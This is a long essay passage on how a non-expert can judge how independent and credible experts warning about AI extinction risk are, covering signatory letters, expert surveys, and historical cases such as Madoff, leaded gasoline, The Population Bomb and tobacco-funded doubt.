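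Y adds evidence only if this second ratio is above 1, meaning Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

Suppose X would believe H 75% of the time if it were true and 25% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 3. Goldman imagines that X is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower is then certain to agree with X whether H is true or false, so his ratio is 100 to 100, or 1, and the total stays at 3 however many followers agree. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but his agreement adds no evidence because the aide has already counted everything he knows.

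Y doesn't have to follow X slavishly for this to happen. If he goes along with X 80% of the time both when X is right and when X is wrong, his ratio is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Rumors often spread through people like this, so hearing a story from a fourth person doesn't necessarily make it more credible.

A critical colleague, by contrast, listens to X's reasons, looks for objections he missed, and agrees only if she can answer them. If she would agree 90% of the time when X is right and 45% of the time when he is wrong, her ratio is 2 and the total rises to 6. Someone who had never heard of X and reached the same conclusion from her own equally accurate experiment would instead raise the total to 9.

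Goldman thinks a novice can often presume that scientists are at least partly independent, because they criticize one another's work. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that a novice should treat experts as fully independent unless the novice has a reason not to. Goldman disagrees, because two people in the same field have often learned from the same third person even if they have never met. He also denies that the larger side in a dispute always deserves more belief. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would still not advise a novice to side with the creationists, because he thinks they depend more on their leaders' opinions than the scientists do.

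### Followers who choose well

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejects one of Goldman's reasons. Goldman says that if several people's opinions depend completely on one another, a listener who knows this and has heard one of them should not be swayed any further by the rest. Coady calls this the non-independence principle and argues that it is not true in general. He thinks Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption, and he finds the examples of gurus and rumors unconvincing.

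The principle can fail when followers are good at choosing whom to follow. Suppose half the experts in a field are right 90% of the time and the other half guess, and the aide cannot tell which is which. An expert she picks at random is right 70% of the time, a ratio of about 2.3. She then meets a man who repeats whatever his chosen expert says, but who is four times as likely to choose a good expert as a guesser. If he follows the expert she picked, the chance that this expert is a good one rises from 50% to 80%. The ratio for the expert's claim then roughly doubles, to about 4.6, even though the follower has no opinion of his own about the claim.

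Goldman's formulas can handle this case. When the claim is true, an expert who asserts it is more likely to be a good one, so a follower who tends to choose good experts is more likely to repeat it. That makes him a discriminating reflector. Coady is right that dependence alone does not make a second opinion worthless, and Goldman is right that the test is whether the second person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

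Goldman's warning will still usually help the aide more than Coady's exception. People who repeat a famous researcher's view of AI often chose him because he was famous, so their agreement gives her little new evidence that he is reliable.

### Ten signatures

Suppose ten people sign a statement, and each signature alone would have a likelihood ratio of 3. If the signatories are fully independent, the combined ratio is ten threes multiplied together, or about 59,000. If nine of them just follow the tenth, the combined ratio is 3.

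Most real groups fall somewhere between. Statisticians face a similar problem when they survey pupils who share a classroom, since thirty pupils from one class reveal less about a country's schools than thirty pupils from different towns. They estimate how many independent answers the group is worth with the "design effect" formula:

effective voices = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of people, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two of their opinions, given the truth. It ranges from 0 for full independence to 1 for pure copying. With ten people and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8 effective voices. Raising 3 to the power of 1.8 gives a ratio of about 7.

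| Correlation among ten signatories | Effective voices | Combined likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 10 | about 59,000 | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | about 320 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | about 7 | 7% |
| 1 (pure followers) | 1 | 3 | 3% |

The same ten signatures can therefore justify near certainty or hardly any change of mind, depending on how independent the signatories are. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of signatories provides no more evidence than two independent people, who together give a likelihood ratio of 9. Three independent people would give a ratio of 27.

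The formula is only a rule of thumb. It correctly describes how precise an average is, but the aide is using it to combine likelihood ratios, and the right answer there depends on how the correlation arose. If there is a 50% chance that all ten signatories copied one person and a 50% chance that they all judged for themselves, the correct ratio is about 3.2. If each of them separately had a 71% chance of copying the same outside source, it is about 17, even though the correlation is 0.5 in both cases. Nobody has measured the correlation among people who warn about AI either, so the aide should use the formula to judge whether a list is worth two independent opinions or twenty, not to produce an exact credence.

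Dependence can also arise among people who each think sensibly. Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people decide in turn after seeing what earlier people chose. Suppose ten researchers decide in this way whether to sign a statement supporting a claim, and all start out thinking the claim is as likely true as false. Each has private evidence that points the right way 75% of the time, and each signs if she thinks the claim is probably true, going by her own evidence in a tie. If the first two sign, the third will sign even if her own evidence is against the claim, because two favorable pieces of evidence outweigh one unfavorable piece, and everyone after her will do the same. The ten signatures then raise the odds that the claim is true only to 9 to 1, the same as the first two alone, because the last eight people would have signed whatever their own evidence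 showed.

### What the signatories signed

In 2023, AI experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

A signature on this sentence gives little information about how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could sign it sincerely, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is as bad, on average, as the certain death of 80 million. So could someone who puts it at 50%. The aide can reasonably take the list as evidence that many informed people do not treat the risk as negligible, but she cannot infer a probability from it.

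The center kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. That difficulty could have made the signatories' opinions more independent or less. Some may have formed their opinion alone years earlier and kept quiet to protect their reputations, in which case their signatures are independent evidence. Others may have signed because respected colleagues already had.

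The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), has more names and a more specific request. In one version, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They say there is "a real risk" that AI will improve too fast for people to understand or control it. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

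When Information Age published *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, the letter had more than 1,250 signatories. The article reports that they "begged" the government to slow AI down, but they asked only for the ability to do so. An employee could want that ability without thinking that anyone should use it yet. The letter also gives no probability of catastrophe.

These employees share employers and data and talk to each other at work, so the aide should expect their opinions to be highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, all 1,171 count as about two independent opinions. Competition between their companies may lower the correlation somewhat, since an OpenAI researcher and an Anthropic researcher have seen different unreleased models.

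Some signatories explained why they signed, and their comments are more helpful than the number of signatures. The security researcher Dawn Song cites her own evaluations, in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. Those evaluations are one of Goldman's independent routes, at least to the claim about capabilities. Laura Weidinger begins with "if it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity", so she is not offering evidence that it will be. Schulman signed partly to help establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else sees a possible need for coordination. Such a signature may be politically useful even if it adds no evidence of the danger.

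Neither list includes the people who read the text and refused to sign. Suppose 10,000 people are emailed a letter and 1,000 sign it. The aide sees the 1,000 names but doesn't know whether the other 9,000 disagreed, were afraid to sign or never opened the email. An organizer who contacts enough people can collect a long list for almost any view.

Interviews can have the same problem. The nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, several of whom spoke openly about human extinction. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety staff are overrepresented. The aide can learn from the interviews what these people think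 and why, but not how common their views are.

### A small world

Warnings from prominent people can be even more closely connected than signatures. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes alarming recent statements by Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. It describes the people who worry about extinction as a "small world" centered on a few nonprofits, and notes that Cotra and Christiano are married.

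The aide should not count a married couple who agree about AI as two people who reached the same conclusion independently. She should ask what each spouse knows that the other does not. Being married does not make either of them a follower, though, and if they argue about AI every evening, they may catch each other's mistakes.

Shared evidence can matter more than friendship. According to Mother Jones, the most influential new evidence is a November 2026 report by METR, the research group where Cotra works. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic removed the most important data before publication, saying competitors could have used it.

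Outsiders therefore cannot check the central finding. A commentator who repeats it would probably have repeated it even if METR had made a mistake, so he is a non-discriminating reflector, even if he is an expert. If twenty commentators become more worried because of the report, the aide has only one new piece of evidence, the report itself, and should judge it by how much she trusts METR.

### Asking a whole field

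A survey can reach people who would never sign a letter. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI several times since 2016. In September 2026 it published the latest results, from answers collected in December 2024, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. SMARTmania reports that about a tenth of the people contacted took part.

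One question was about how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,489 people who answered gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, which is higher because some gave very high numbers. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less, a quarter said 25% or more, and some said 100%. According to Astral Codex Ten, 72% also wanted researchers to give AI safety a higher priority.

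People often shorten the question when they repeat the result. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". But the question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, and it was not conditional on continued development.

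That missing assumption also makes low answers harder to interpret. A reader commenting on Hanania's article points out that some optimists may expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, their low answers already assume regulation, and a council member who concludes from them that regulation is unnecessary has misunderstood them.

The median was 5% in the 2023 edition, when 1,321 people answered the same question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). It later doubled to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a modest change in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

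Hanania thinks a non-expert can usually trust experts who agree, but that experts on AI risk "can't agree on anything". He is right that they disagree about the probability. Someone who estimates 25% gives odds 33 times as high as someone who estimates 1%, and the aide cannot honestly tell her employer that the field has settled on 10%. Yet about three quarters of respondents put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 1% or higher. That is enough agreement to matter for a decision if, as another of Hanania's readers argues, policy should be much the same whether the chance is 2% or 17%.

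### What a survey fixes

A survey's organizers choose whom to ask before they know the answers, so they can report how many people are worried and how many are not. Respondents answer separately, which makes them less likely to follow one another, and they don't have to defend a public position. Perhaps most usefully, each person gives a probability instead of endorsing a statement someone else wrote.

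AI Impacts also has people take its survey while thinking aloud to find out how they understand the questions, according to its *FAQ*. It asks about some topics in several ways because answers change with the wording. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but they did not give a 50% chance that machines could fully take over every occupation until 2116. Those events sound nearly identical, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a firm forecast in mind. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the framing of the extinction question.

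### What it leaves

Non-response is the most obvious weakness. If half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and only a tenth of the people invited took part, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Those limits are extreme because they assume that everyone who didn't respond thought alike. The 2023 edition, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), had a somewhat better response rate of about 15%, with 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses.

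In an online discussion of that edition, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one person suggested that unconcerned researchers might not have bothered to open the survey. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance would represent only about 20% of the field. Another participant replied that a threefold difference was implausibly large because the invitation described a survey about AI progress, not its dangers.

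The reply is persuasive but doesn't rule out a smaller effect. If worried researchers were twice as likely to take part in the 2024 edition, the half of respondents who gave at least 10% would represent a third of the field, so the worry would still be far from rare.

A self-selected audience can produce a much larger gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event whose attendees gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began. Self-selection is probably not the whole explanation, because the organizers changed the question slightly and asked it more than two years after the 2023 survey. But people who attend an evening event about AI risk are not a representative sample of the public.

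A larger sample reduces chance error but doesn't make the respondents more representative. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The margin of error from chance alone is about 9 percentage points in either direction. For AI Impacts' larger sample, it is less than 3 points, but that calculation assumes that the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

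Even if every researcher responded to a survey, their answers would not be fully independent, because they share much of their training. Researchers who publish at the same conferences read the same papers and often had the same supervisors. If the whole field has made a mistake, a survey of the whole field will repeat it. Many respondents may also know little about safety research, as Field found in a smaller survey.

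People also choose their field partly because of what they already believe, just as worried people may be more likely to found AI companies. These choices could raise the survey's estimates of danger if the field attracts people who expect AI to transform the world, or lower them if it deters people who consider AI too dangerous to build. The aide can't tell which effect is larger, so she should treat the survey as good evidence of what AI researchers believe and weaker evidence of what AI will do.

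### Skeptics can follow each other too

People who doubt the danger also share employers, disciplines and intellectual leaders. Ten skeptics' denials, each with a likelihood ratio of one third, would lower a 10% credence in the danger to about 0.0002% if they were fully independent, but only to about 1.5% if their correlation were 0.5.

Researchers' employers and disciplines seem to affect their views on at least one important question. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more skeptical than employees of the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. The employees may have seen better evidence, or the academics may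 be less influenced by company enthusiasm. In either case, ten doubtful professors or ten worried engineers from one company do not amount to ten separate confirmations.

Skeptics look up to well-known figures such as Yann LeCun and have their own influential texts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* presents AI as a tool that people can control without drastic measures and that is likely to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. A columnist who calls AI a normal technology after reading the essay adds almost no independent support for that view, while an economist who had separately measured how slowly companies adopt AI would add much more.

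Two critics in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* seem to have come to their doubts in different ways. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects that predictions of doom are too vague to prove or disprove. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks an AI system would probably fail to make a deadly virus because every ingredient, temperature and step would have to be right. The aide has more reason to count them separately than if they had both quoted LeCun.

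However, Khlaaf and Xing support somewhat different conclusions. Khlaaf's objection, if correct, weakens the evidence for catastrophe without showing that it won't happen, while Xing's covers only one way it might happen. The aide should take the same care with people who warn about AI, since one may fear engineered viruses and another the gradual loss of human control. Both think AI is dangerous, but she can't count them as two people warning of the same danger.

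A small group of skeptics could outweigh a much larger group of people who warn. If ten signatories with a correlation of 0.5 have a combined ratio of 7, and three independent skeptics have a combined ratio of 1/27, the aide's credence should fall from 10% to about 3%. If the skeptics copied each other and the people who warn are independent, the aide's credence should rise.

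## When the filter rejects true warnings and passes false ones

Each test so far gives the aide a reason to discount somebody, and a person who applies them loosely can end up discounting everybody. Suppose her council member says that company executives warn about AI to sell it, that people who quit those companies are bitter, and that professors have never seen the unreleased systems. Each objection is valid for some speakers, but together they cover nearly everyone who could give a warning.

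### A filter nobody can pass

The council member would reject every warning whether AI were dangerous or safe, so her rejections have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her credence. Her mistake is to add that "nobody credible is worried" and feel safer.

Silence from credible people is reassuring only if somebody could count as credible. Suppose she starts at 10% and would trust an engineer at the state's cybersecurity office. If he is as reliable as the earlier speaker with no stake (who warned 80% of the time when the danger was real and 20% when it was not), his warning would raise her credence to 31% and his silence would lower it to 2.7%. Overall there is a 26% chance that he will warn, and the two results, weighted by their chances, average out to her starting point:

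0.26 × 31% + 0.74 × 2.7% ≈ 10%

The same balance holds for any evidence. If one possible result would lower her credence, another would have to raise it, so if no warning from anyone could raise it, the absence of warnings can't lower it.

This suggests a test she can apply before she reads the next warning. She writes down one person whose warning would count and roughly how much it would change her mind. The person should be someone who might actually speak, and it must be possible to meet all her conditions at once. "An engineer who has worked on the newest models but never taken money from an AI company" describes almost nobody, because the companies pay the people who work on their models. She should also check whether the person she names has already given a warning. If he gives one later and she thinks of a new reason to ignore him, she can ask whether she would have ignored a reassurance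 for the same reason.

A non-expert may be right to ignore all the speakers even if she can't name anyone she would trust. Phrenologists, for example, couldn't read personality from the shape of a skull, however honest they were. But then the speakers' claims give her no evidence for or against the danger, so she has to look at the arguments or keep the credence she had.

People convinced that AI is dangerous can filter out skeptics in the same way. They may say that a skeptic at an AI company is protecting his salary, that an academic skeptic hasn't read the safety research, and that a skeptic who has read it can't face the truth. They would then dismiss every reassurance whether or not AI was safe, so the lack of "serious" skeptics should not add to their alarm. They could test their filter by naming someone whose reassurance they would accept, such as a safety researcher who has spent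 years on the problem and might one day decide that it is solved.

A filter that some speakers can pass may still reject speakers whose warnings are true. Three older disputes have gone on long enough for us to compare what people thought of the messenger with what they would have learned from a brief look at the argument.

### Madoff and the informer who wanted a reward

In May 2000 Harry Markopolos, who worked for a Boston investment firm, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, that Bernard Madoff's investment fund might be a fraud. He suspected a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays earlier investors with money from later ones. He submitted further versions of the complaint in March 2001 and October 2005. Madoff confessed in December 2008.

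Markopolos was not an ideal witness. In the version in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), he wrote that he deserved any reward for uncovering fraud, admitted he had no inside knowledge, and offered to go undercover in disguise. He also said he didn't consider his firm and Madoff's competitors. But according to International Business Times' *Business Books*, he later wrote that he first reported Madoff out of self-interest, to remove a competing manager.

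The SEC lawyers who handled the 2005 complaint noticed some of this. When Simona Suh, the attorney on the case, testified under oath to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009), investigators showed her an email in which her branch chief, Meaghan Cheung, had "some qualms" about this self-described fraud analyst. *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*, a defense by her lawyers at Morvillo Abramowitz, explains why she was cautious. A short-seller (a trader who profits when a share price falls) had once sent her a baseless tip so that he could trade on the bad news. Markopolos pressed her for information about the investigation, threatened to go to the press, and plainly despised the SEC.

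Cheung's lawyers also point to an email Markopolos sent to his associates in October 2005, about a week before he took his complaint to the SEC's Boston office again. The email, with the subject line "Possible Madoff Plays for your Personal Accounts", explained how to profit if a scandal became public. Cheung was therefore at least partly right about Markopolos's motives, even though his warning about Madoff was true.

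His motives also had different implications for his credibility. A reward for exposing fraud normally pays only if there is a fraud, so it gives an informer more reason to report a real one than an imaginary one. A trader who bets on a scandal, however, can profit from a false story if other people believe it for a week. Someone who treats both motives as the same kind of personal gain will distrust the reward-seeker too much.

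Markopolos's argument required little more than division. Madoff said he bought shares in 30 to 35 large companies and limited his losses with options (contracts to buy or sell at a set price) that covered the full value of the shares. Markopolos estimated that the strategy held between $3 billion and $7 billion or more. On May 2, 2000, all the call options of the relevant kind on the Chicago exchange covered about $7.9 billion of shares. Madoff would have needed 89% of them at $7 billion and 38% at $3 billion, and other traders could hardly have missed even the smaller share.

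Madoff's reported returns were just as odd. He reported a loss in only 3 of 87 months, while the market fell in 26. In August 1998, the market dropped 14.58% and he reported a gain of 0.30%.

A non-expert could have followed this, though she couldn't have known whether Madoff had some other way to buy options. SEC examiners believed he did, because they understood that he traded in Europe. That answer could also be checked. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009) summarized for the Senate his findings as the SEC's inspector general. One team of examiners drafted a letter asking an industry regulator for Madoff's trading data but never sent it, because the data would have taken too long to review. Another team's manager asked a financial institution Madoff had named about certain trades, was told there had been none, and did nothing further. The lawyers on the 2005 complaint learned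 that Madoff held no options on a date they had asked about, and they did nothing further either.

Markopolos claimed to have suspected fraud in "about five minutes" (ABC News, *Madoff Whistleblower Slams SEC*) and estimated that working it out took him four hours (The Washington Times, 2009). He was an expert describing his own success, so the aide should expect to need longer.

It is less clear how much the staff's opinion of Markopolos mattered. Suh testified that his request for a bounty had no effect on her and that she gave little thought to his motives. She was concerned instead that he had no personal knowledge of the fraud. But according to International Business Times, officials later said that the SEC had seen him as out for personal gain. Kotz found that the staff expressed "skepticism and disbelief" almost at once, but he attributed much of the failure to inexperience and poor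 follow-up.

Other warnings suggest that a better messenger might not have helped. In 2003 a respected hedge fund manager told the SEC that he doubted Madoff was trading options in the volume he claimed. In 2004 SEC examiners found another firm's internal emails, one of which explained step by step why Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading. The firm's staff were discussing their own investment and had no reason to impress a regulator. The SEC examined Madoff after each warning and missed the fraud both times.

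The staff also neglected Markopolos's record, the most useful fact they had about him. The Boston office told Cheung that Markopolos had very good sources but could be credulous, and that some of his tips had become very good cases while others came to nothing. Suh said they "really didn't give much thought or time" to this. Even if only one in five of his tips had been sound, the chance of a fraud worth billions would have justified mailing a letter.

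Meanwhile, people who offered reassurance were readily believed. Examiners told Cheung's team that their recent inspection had dealt with most of the allegations, although Suh understood that they had focused on a different offense, trading ahead of customers' orders. Fairfield Greenwich, a firm that had placed its clients' money with Madoff, said it had checked him thoroughly. Kotz found that investors were reassured by the SEC's examinations, which Madoff mentioned to anyone who hesitated. The SEC and the investors were relying on each other, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

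The Washington Times put the suspected fraud at $50 billion, although much of that was profit that existed only on Madoff's statements. ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says* mentions a finding that his firm made none of the trades it claimed during perhaps 13 of the scheme's 20 or so years. Investors still lost many billions of dollars of their own money, much of it invested after Markopolos's first complaint.

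### Leaded gasoline and the expert with the most data

In the dispute over leaded gasoline, the man with the best standing was wrong. American companies began selling the fuel in 1923 because a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, although lead was already well known as a poison. A slide presentation from a British climate research center, CCCEP (2015), quotes Benjamin Franklin's remark that the opinion of lead's "mischievous Effect" was at least 60 years old in his day. It also reports that about 15 workers who made leaded gasoline were put in straitjackets in 1924.

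At a government conference the next year, Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on industrial disease, argued against the fuel. Robert Kehoe, a physician who worked for the industry, defended it. Companies that made or sold the lead additive provided most of the funding for his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati for decades. Kehoe said he would change his mind if someone showed him evidence of harm to the public. His laboratory then produced most of the evidence on the subject for about forty years.

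By the 1960s Kehoe would have been at the top of Anderson's ladder of expertise, because he was a leader in his field and other researchers built on his findings. Many doctors agreed with him, but they mostly relied on his measurements, so their agreement added little independent support. His funding was the obvious reason to doubt him.

His main challenger, Clair Patterson, was a geochemist famous for calculating the age of the earth from lead in meteorites. In 1965 he argued that industry had contaminated people's bodies with lead. He had no medical training, so physicians could easily say he was outside his field. But he had nothing obvious to gain, and he lost research funding from the oil industry after he spoke out. A paper from the Oxford Lead Symposium credits him with showing that people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. It also reports that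 the lead industry was quick to dismiss early medical studies of low-level exposure because of flaws in their methods.

A short look at Kehoe's argument would have exposed a gap. He found lead in workers who handled leaded gasoline and also in workers who did not, and he concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. But his comparison group worked at the same plant. People elsewhere were also exposed to lead, through paint, food cans and, increasingly, exhaust fumes. His comparison could show that lead was common, but not that it was natural or harmless.

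The aide could have spotted this without knowing any chemistry, and it would have given her serious doubts about Kehoe. She could not have checked Patterson's figures, which depended on an exceptionally clean laboratory, so she would still have been unsure whether he was right. Because so many children breathed the fumes, doubt would have been enough to justify some precautions.

Kehoe considered adults safe if their blood contained less than 80 micrograms of lead per deciliter. US health officials now flag children for follow-up at 3.5. The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles only in 1996. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022) that the fuel had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a combined total of about 824 million points. Trust in Kehoe accounts for only part of that loss,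 because the companies would have fought for a profitable product even without him.

### The Population Bomb

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any crash programs.

Ehrlich would have passed most tests of the messenger. He was a professor at a leading university, he studied populations, and no company paid him to frighten people. Other writers agreed with him, including William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, in *Famine 1975!* (1967). *The Population Bomb* sold about two million copies and made Ehrlich a celebrity, but he could hardly have counted on that when he wrote it. The best reason for caution was that he specialized in butterflies, while his forecast depended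 on how fast farmers could grow more food.

The argument's first step, that the population was growing by about 2% a year and would double in 35 years, was correct. The second was that food production could not keep up. Indian farmers had just begun planting new high-yield wheat, and in the spring of 1968 they harvested about 16.5 million tons, up from 11.4 million the year before. One good harvest after a drought proves little, so a careful reader might still have feared a famine, but she had no reason to accept that every crash program must fail when one already seemed to be working.

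Famines killed millions of people in the 1970s, in Bangladesh and Ethiopia among other places, but not the hundreds of millions Ehrlich had forecast. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and food production has grown faster. Ehrlich and his wife Anne argued in *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009) that the original book had drawn attention to real problems and had, if anything, been too optimistic about the future. They may turn out to be right about the environment in general, but the forecast about the 1970s was wrong.

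The harm from this false alarm is hard to measure. Ehrlich supported a proposal to stop sending food to countries that seemed beyond help, and he thought India was one. If the US government had adopted it, many people might have starved because of a mistaken forecast. India did sterilize about eight million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure, but its family-planning program was older than the book, and nobody can say how much of the coercion to blame on Ehrlich. People have also used his mistake to dismiss later warnings from other scientists about other dangers, though it is a poor reason to doubt them.

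### Why outsiders often notice first

A rule against trusting scientists outside their own field would have led people to dismiss Ehrlich's false warning, but also Patterson's true one. There are often no experts on a new danger when someone first notices it. Physicians who studied lead were looking for poisoned workers and had little reason to ask how much lead an unpolluted person would carry. Patterson asked that question because stray lead kept spoiling his measurements of rocks. Markopolos found Madoff's fraud because his employer wanted to copy Madoff's product.

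Most outsiders who announce a new danger are wrong. Suppose that over several decades people report 100 real dangers and 1,000 imaginary ones. Outsiders are the first to report 60 of the real ones and 900 of the imaginary ones, and established experts are the first to report the rest. About 6% of the outsiders' warnings are true, compared with 29% of the experts'. Someone who ignores every outsider will be right about 94% of the outsiders' warnings but will miss 60 of the 100 real dangers.

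In the same figures, outsiders give 60% of the true warnings and 90% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of two thirds. The aide should give any warning on this list about a 9% chance of being true before she knows who is speaking, and lower that only to 6% if she learns that it came from an outsider. This is a fair reason to read established experts first, but not much of a reason to skip the outsiders if acting on a true warning would prevent a great deal of harm.

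### Reputations that money can buy

Expertise and honesty are also harder to judge when somebody has paid to change how they look. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American tobacco companies did this after researchers linked smoking to cancer. The companies' heads met in New York in December 1953 and hired a public relations firm. They then set up a research committee and put Clarence Cook Little, a distinguished geneticist and former president of the University of Michigan, in charge of its science. The committee paid for real research, much of it into other possible causes of cancer, and its existence helped the companies say that whether smoking caused cancer was still an open question.

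Frederick Seitz, the climate doubter whom Levy mentions, earned his reputation in physics but also advised the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds on medical research. Oreskes and Conway found that he and a few other eminent physicists repeatedly took the doubting side in disputes, including those over secondhand smoke, acid rain and global warming. The companies and think tanks that promoted these men could rely on their real credentials because the audience couldn't tell one science from another.

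Attacks on a critic's reputation work the same way. In a 1996 Wall Street Journal article, Seitz accused the scientists who wrote a United Nations climate report of corrupting peer review by changing a chapter after other scientists had approved it. The chapter's lead author, Benjamin Santer, had made the changes in response to reviewers' comments, as the rules required. The newspaper's readers had no easy way to know that, so they could remember only the accusation of misconduct.

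In an honest field, a leading scientist's denial might lower a 10% credence in a danger to 2.7%, as the earlier reassurance from someone with no stake did. But if an industry can search for a willing scientist and pay for his publicity, a leading figure might issue a denial 95% of the time when the danger is unreal and 90% of the time when it is real. The denial should then lower the credence only to 9.5%, even though the scientist is just as eminent and may sincerely believe what he says. An accusation against a critic is equally weak evidence if the company would accuse any critic.

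People can also manufacture alarm. The short-seller who deceived Cheung did so, and a law firm hoping to sue a company might pay for research that makes the company's product look dangerous. The aide can therefore ask how a speaker became the person journalists call about this subject. She may need only a few minutes to find out who funds his laboratory or institute and whether he earned his reputation in the field he is discussing. If someone has accused him of misconduct, she can check whether the accuser names a specific act and whether anyone without a stake has confirmed it.

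### What famous failures cannot measure

Madoff, leaded gasoline and *The Population Bomb* are famous because of how they turned out, so they can't show how often judging warnings by the messenger fails. Suppose people give 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are true. One official judges them using sensible cues about the speakers, and another rejects 60% of them at random.

| | Official who uses sensible cues | Official who rejects at random |
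|---|---|---|
| True warnings rejected | 30 | 30 |
| False warnings rejected | 855 | 570 |
| True warnings accepted | 20 | 20 |
| False warnings accepted | 95 | 380 |

Of the warnings that the first official accepts, 17% are true, compared with 5% for the second. A historian could write a book about 30 tragic dismissals by either official, so such a book would not show this difference.

Published collections of past warnings can leave out false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, write that in most cases in the European series *Late lessons from early warnings*, people had a warning and took no preventive action. The European Environment Agency, which publishes the series, acknowledges that its first volume, from 2001, left a gap by not analyzing precautions that later proved unnecessary. In a review of that volume, also titled *Late lessons from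 early warnings*, Maynard objected that we can't know how often regulators "get things right".

The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to measuring an error rate when he studied 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s about technologies that included fluoridation, birth control pills and nuclear weapons testing. Another researcher had listed the cases in the 1970s because they were controversial, before their outcomes were certain. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than when they came from a government official or an advocacy group. They were also more often true when they appeared alone than when other health scares were already in the news. Heavily promoted warnings were neither more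 nor less likely to be true.

This supports the aide's habit of looking at institutions first and gives her a reason not to hold publicity against a warning. But 31 cases are too few to give her a dependable likelihood ratio. Suppose 16 of them had come from scientific institutions and 12 of those had proved true. The likelihood ratio for an institutional source would be about 2.2, but it would fall to about 1.6 if later research reversed the verdict on two of the 12. The list also leaves out warnings that never became controversial, which would include most of the wrongly ignored ones. And according to the review, Rachel Carson wrote *Silent Spring* (1962), her attack on DDT and other pesticides, as a journalist and a citizen, when she was not working at a scientific institution.

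A better study would begin with a complete list of warnings, including the ones nobody acted on. After the Madoff case, Kotz considered recommending that the SEC record the nature and source of every tip, whether the staff acted on it, and who made that decision. Researchers could use such records to compare tips from rivals, reward-seekers, former employees and anonymous strangers.

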